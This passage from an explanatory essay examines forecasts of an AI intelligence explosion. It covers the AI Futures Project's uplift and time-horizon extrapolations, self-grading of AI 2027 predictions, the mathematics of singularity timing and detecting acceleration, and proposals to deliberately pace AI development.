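All of these alternative values are plausible. Anthropic's staff put uplift at 4 in an April survey. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 in its median case. Kokotajlo preferred a lower figure because AI systems can complete coding tasks even if they do them less efficiently than people.

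The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually good model. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two figures also aren't really comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is an average from a different survey.

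If staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same but the starting point is too high. If the true excess is half what staff report, it must double one more time, which delays Kokotajlo's date by five months.

The threshold is also debatable. One reader of the August update objected that a tool can make people many times faster and still be useless without them. If AI did 95 per cent of the coding instantly and people did the rest, engineers would be 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them couldn't finish anything. The forecasters reply, in effect, that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks, and their full model assumes this. That seems reasonable, but a 20-fold speedup doesn't guarantee that AI can already do them all.

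Still, uplift is probably a better quantity to extrapolate than the time horizon. It directly measures how much AI helps with coding, and forecasters don't have to decide whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or a hundred.

The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident, but he had chosen the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledge that they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

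### Why the dates jumped in November

Lifland and colleagues started with an estimate, taken from METR's report, that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's team therefore tried several simple extrapolations, and also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the new estimate.

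| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

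The forecast dates are fairly close together, but the methods rely heavily on METR's report and on accounts from Anthropic and its staff. If those sources overstate the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early. At the bottom of METR's range for the overall pace, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, the value Lifland and colleagues assumed for May.

The earliest date is probably the least reliable, because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. When the forecasters also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the remaining runs gave later dates. They investigated why the model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion. Filtering the runs matches the forecast to the latest measurement but doesn't fix whatever caused the error.

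The forecasts are for a superhuman AI researcher, although the full title of the November update says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. The straight-line method reaches a superhuman researcher without any further acceleration. Whether an explosion follows depends on the returns to research, and the December model gave close to even odds that these would be high enough. Lifland and colleagues do expect rapid progress, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

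### Grading the predictions for 2025

The group can also check its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give a score of 1 to a quantity that changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 to one that changed half as fast. Averaged over categories of prediction, progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they put the figure nearer 75 per cent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

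The results varied. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 per cent. The 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the original model, and at 0.66 times when compared with an erroneous graph that the group had published.

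The forecasters convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's duration by that pace. The scenario started in April 2025 and reached an automated coder 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 28 months and ends in mid-2027. At 90 per cent it ends in March 2027, and at 65 per cent it ends near the end of that year.

This is a good way to hold forecasters to their predictions, although in this case they graded themselves. It is less useful for dating an explosion. So far they have graded only the part of the scenario before AI does most of the research, so a good score doesn't show that the forecast of later acceleration is right. The average also mixes revenue and data-centre construction with measures of what AI systems can do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found AI's effect on software research behind schedule. By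 November, Lifland and colleagues considered it five months ahead because of METR's report.

### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

Forecasters have measurements of past benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, and reasonable estimates of past computing power. They have to project how computing power and staff will grow. Their estimates of present uplift are partly measurement and partly judgement, based on a few experiments and on what staff report. They rely mostly on judgement for the threshold for an automated coder, the shape of the curve beyond today's data and how quickly research taste improves.

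The shape of the time-horizon curve moved the date most in the December model. When Kokotajlo replaced his super-exponential with an exponential and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the automated coder became 2034, five years later than before. Shortening the doubling time to four months moved the exponential forecast up to 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that the parameter controlling how much easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. No other single input in these forecasts has as large a reported effect, and past data barely constrain this one.

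Kwa therefore built a model that doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it assumes that AI never quite automates all research. Its median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His result gives some support to the equations but less to the date, because he took his parameters partly from other forecasting models.

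In Kwa's version, the date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much additional effective compute is needed to automate more of the work. He assumes that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing at his starting rate of about 13-fold a year, with no acceleration from automation, going from 50 to 99 per cent would take 2.7 years at the low end of that range and 7.5 years at the high end.

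## How precise could a predicted date be?

A forecaster would have trouble giving a precise date for an intelligence explosion even if they had the right growth law and knew exactly when AI systems would take over all AI research. The time between that takeover and the explosion depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well, and may depend partly on chance.

### A small error in the exponent

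Under the law dA/dt = kA^p, the singularity comes 1/((p − 1)g) after full automation, where g is the growth rate when automation is complete. The date therefore depends on how far p is above 1, and a small percentage error in p can be a large percentage error in p − 1. The table assumes g is 0.154 a month, which would double software efficiency every 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

| p | Time to singularity | Values of p that put the date within three months of this |
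|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 65 months | 1.096 to 1.105 |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 1.33 to 1.48 |
| 1.8 | 8 months | 1.58 to 2.27 |

Existing estimates of r are far too imprecise to predict a date. Li and colleagues quote an estimate from Chan and colleagues with a 90 per cent interval of 0.727 to 2.094. If β is 1.01, p is between 0.72 and 2.1. The singularity comes after about six months if p is 2.1 and never comes if p is 0.72.

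Even a doubling time of 4.5 months is ambiguous. If it describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, because growth speeds up, and the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months. Confusing the two readings could put a forecast off by more than two months, before accounting for any real uncertainty.

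### Why the average wait is infinite

To turn the interval for r into a range of dates, Li and colleagues assume that r follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They keep β at 1.01 and the starting growth rate at 0.154 a month. The distribution gives these chances for the smooth growth curve:

| Time after full automation | Chance that the singularity has come |
|---|---|
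| 1 year | 25% |
| 2 years | 47% |
| 5 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 69% |
| Ever | 74% |

If a singularity occurs, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. Li and colleagues say that these figures are a check on their calculation and aren't evidence for the interval or the distribution they started from.

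The average wait is infinite, even if we count only the cases where the singularity comes. Suppose p is equally likely to have any value between 1 and 1.8. It has a one-half chance of being between 1.4 and 1.8, where the wait is at least 8 months, so this band adds at least 4 months to the average. It has a one-quarter chance of being between 1.2 and 1.4, where the wait is at least 16 months, which adds at least another 4. The band from 1.1 to 1.2 also adds at least 4, as does each successive band half as wide and closer to 1. There are infinitely many of these bands, so the total has no limit.

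A forecaster should therefore report a median, or the chance of a singularity by particular dates. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but that average would tend to keep rising as the forecaster added runs.

The very long waits don't mean much, because the equation assumes a fixed stock of chips and nobody expects the stock to stay fixed for decades.

### Improvements that arrive at random

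Li and colleagues also ask how uncertain the date would be if p were known exactly. They replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement raises software efficiency by a fixed percentage, which makes the next likely to arrive sooner. With improvements of 10 per cent and p at 1.39, the first takes 19 days on average, and the average wait for each later one is 3.6 per cent shorter than for the one before.

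| Size of each improvement | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits mostly cancel out over hundreds of small improvements, but if progress comes in a few big steps, a single wait can make up most of the total. With tenfold improvements, the first takes about 15 months on average, well over half of the expected total. The ranges extend further on the late side because one slow early improvement is enough to cause a long delay, while a very early singularity requires several quick improvements in a row.

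These ranges are probably too narrow for any given average date, because real improvements differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. They also solve one case with unequal improvements exactly, and find a spread about a third wider than for doublings with the same average date.

Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research. Li and colleagues call the size of an improvement a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart, and they repeatedly describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. But unless progress comes in very large steps, not knowing p makes the date much more uncertain than luck does. In their model, whether there is a singularity depends only on whether r is above 1, not on luck.

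### A forecast that doesn't settle down

The uncertainty in the predicted date shrinks in calendar time as the date approaches, but Li and colleagues prove that it stays the same relative to the time remaining. This is because, after each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole.

If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time until the singularity is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is about two to seven months when doublings are expected to take a month, and about two to seven weeks when they are expected to take a week. The late end of the range is always more than three times as far away as the early end.

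The best forecast also changes over time. The expected date moves a day later for each day without an improvement, and moves earlier when an improvement arrives. The first doubling would move it four and a half months earlier. So a forecaster who knows the growth law perfectly may still have to revise the date by months. Revisions like those the AI Futures Project has made aren't in themselves a sign of a bad model, although that group also changed its model and parameters.

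### How soon could an observer tell?

Perhaps it would be enough to recognise an explosion once it had started. Li and colleagues calculate how long this would take under conditions that strongly favour the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how often improvements arrived at the start. The observer only has to decide whether the rate stays constant, which means steady exponential growth, or rises by a known amount with each improvement.

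That amount, ℓ, is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate. If each improvement raises efficiency by a fraction h, then

ℓ = (p − 1) × ln(1 + h)

With p at 1.39 and improvements of 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372. This is hard to see in any single wait, because random waits of this kind vary by as much as their own average. But the evidence builds up quickly, since each later wait differs more from what steady growth would predict. After n improvements, the typical result under either possibility is about ℓn^(3/2)/√12 standard deviations from the dividing line between them. Setting this equal to z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the error the observer will accept, gives

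n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

If the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real acceleration are both 5 per cent, z is 1.645. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second 8.98, so n is about 29. The formula is an approximation for small ℓ, and the exact answer is 30.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
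| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

With 10 per cent improvements, the observer needs about 11 of the 17 months to confirm the acceleration. By then software is about 17 times as efficient as at the start, and progress is three times as fast. When progress is lumpy, the date is harder to predict and the acceleration takes longer to confirm.

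A real observer would know less than the calculation assumes. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that someone who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 10 per cent improvements, that would leave only about three months. If ℓ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the observer decides only once, after a number of improvements chosen in advance. Someone who ran the same test after every improvement would raise more false alarms.

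Real improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it had grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. It isn't obvious how many new ideas the release contained.

However, evaluators inside a company can look at staff numbers, computing power and how much work AI systems do, as well as the timing of improvements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to someone with such information, so it doesn't show that an explosion must be two-thirds over before anyone notices.

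### Telling that growth has changed, but not how

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each of four real data series. It then checked how well the curves predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

Three of the four series had sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines described them best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth series, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models,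 so a change would have been hard to detect.

Epoch AI adds that several other accelerating curves fitted each series well, so it couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. This is a serious problem for predicting a date, because a hyperbola has a singularity at a specific date, unlike a pair of straight lines.

### What finite data leave open

More data would help, but as Ord argues, even a perfect record of past returns couldn't settle whether growth will be singular.

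Suppose researchers track software efficiency perfectly while it rises a thousandfold, and find that p is exactly 1.39 throughout. By then, 15.5 of the 16.65 months before the predicted singularity have passed. Their data still can't show whether p will stay at 1.39, which would put the singularity about five weeks away, or fall to 1 at that point, in which case efficiency would keep doubling about every nine days and the singularity would never come.

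For most purposes, though, both futures contain an intelligence explosion. Under this law, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after nine-tenths of the wait, which is 15 months in the example. Later events don't affect that date. A forecaster can therefore avoid Ord's problem by predicting when progress will reach a given speed.

But any predicted date is still sensitive to the exponent p. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 7 months if p is 1.8 and after 58 months if p is 1.1. To reach that speed, software has to become about 370 times as efficient if p is 1.39 and ten billion times as efficient if p is 1.1. Forethought's lowest assumption was that software could improve a millionfold, which would make progress only about four times as fast if p is 1.1. An exponent close to 1 therefore delays the explosion and makes it more likely that software will reach its limits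 first.

Ord describes growth near the boundary as "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences, but measurements of AI capability are rough. He suggests also watching whether the returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the time for each round of improvement can shrink.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Predicting an intelligence explosion could change its timing, because people may respond by trying to delay it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option of slowing down but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. They also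 acknowledged that it is hard to predict exactly how much automating AI research will speed up progress.

In September, Chan and colleagues proposed specific measures, including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and international agreements to pace progress.

Decisions of this kind could move the date by more than all the randomness in the 10 per cent example. Li and colleagues consider what happens if developers divert part of the automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. With λ at 1.40, diverting a quarter of the workforce lengthens the wait from 17 months to 25, and diverting half lengthens it to 44. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity, but diverting a growing share can prevent it. To prevent it in their example, developers would have to divert 47 per cent of the workforce by the time AI was ten times as capable as at the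 start, and 85 per cent by the time it was a thousand times as capable. The delay depends heavily on λ, and 1.40 is a doubtful value. If λ is 0.5, diverting half the workforce lengthens the wait by only about 40 per cent.

A forecast could also bring the date closer. The signatories describe intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. A government might spend more on AI if it expected a rival to reach an intelligence explosion in two years, and investors might do the same if they expected large profits.

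Unconditional dates are hard to test because people can deliberately slow AI development. If a forecaster predicts an explosion in 2028 and governments respond by restricting AI research, the lack of an explosion that year would be little evidence about the growth law. The AI Futures Project deals with this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings could mean that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, but he also notes that AI companies could choose to stop or that others could stop them.

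### What people can know early

Forecasters can say useful things before they can name a year. Unlike a single median date, a table of probabilities like the one above shows a government that it might have less than a year between full automation and the singularity, and that the singularity might never come.

Forecasts can also give conditional dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research from evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks METR's assessment of Anthropic strongly supports the first and moderately supports the second. A forecast can make the same distinction. For example, if software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months at full automation and p is between 1.33 and 1.48, a singularity would follow 14 to 20 months later. People can then check each condition separately, and if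 one is wrong, they know which part of the forecast to change.

Companies can define warning signs without predicting a date. Anthropic, for example, defined a threshold for dramatic acceleration before reaching it. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document that companies file before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, whether those systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, how fast AI is progressing and how the companies divide their research spending.

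Li and colleagues' model gives a reason to tie such signs to the current doubling time instead of the calendar. With doubling-sized improvements and p at 1.39, a government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at full automation, so the government would have to start before full automation. A government that needs only three months could wait until the doubling time had fallen to about six weeks.

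Acting earlier means accepting more false alarms. If the ideal observer of 10 per cent improvements accepts a 20 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent, the formula requires about 18 improvements instead of 29. The observer could then decide after a little over eight months, about three months sooner. Whether deciding sooner is better depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a late response, which a growth model can't determine.
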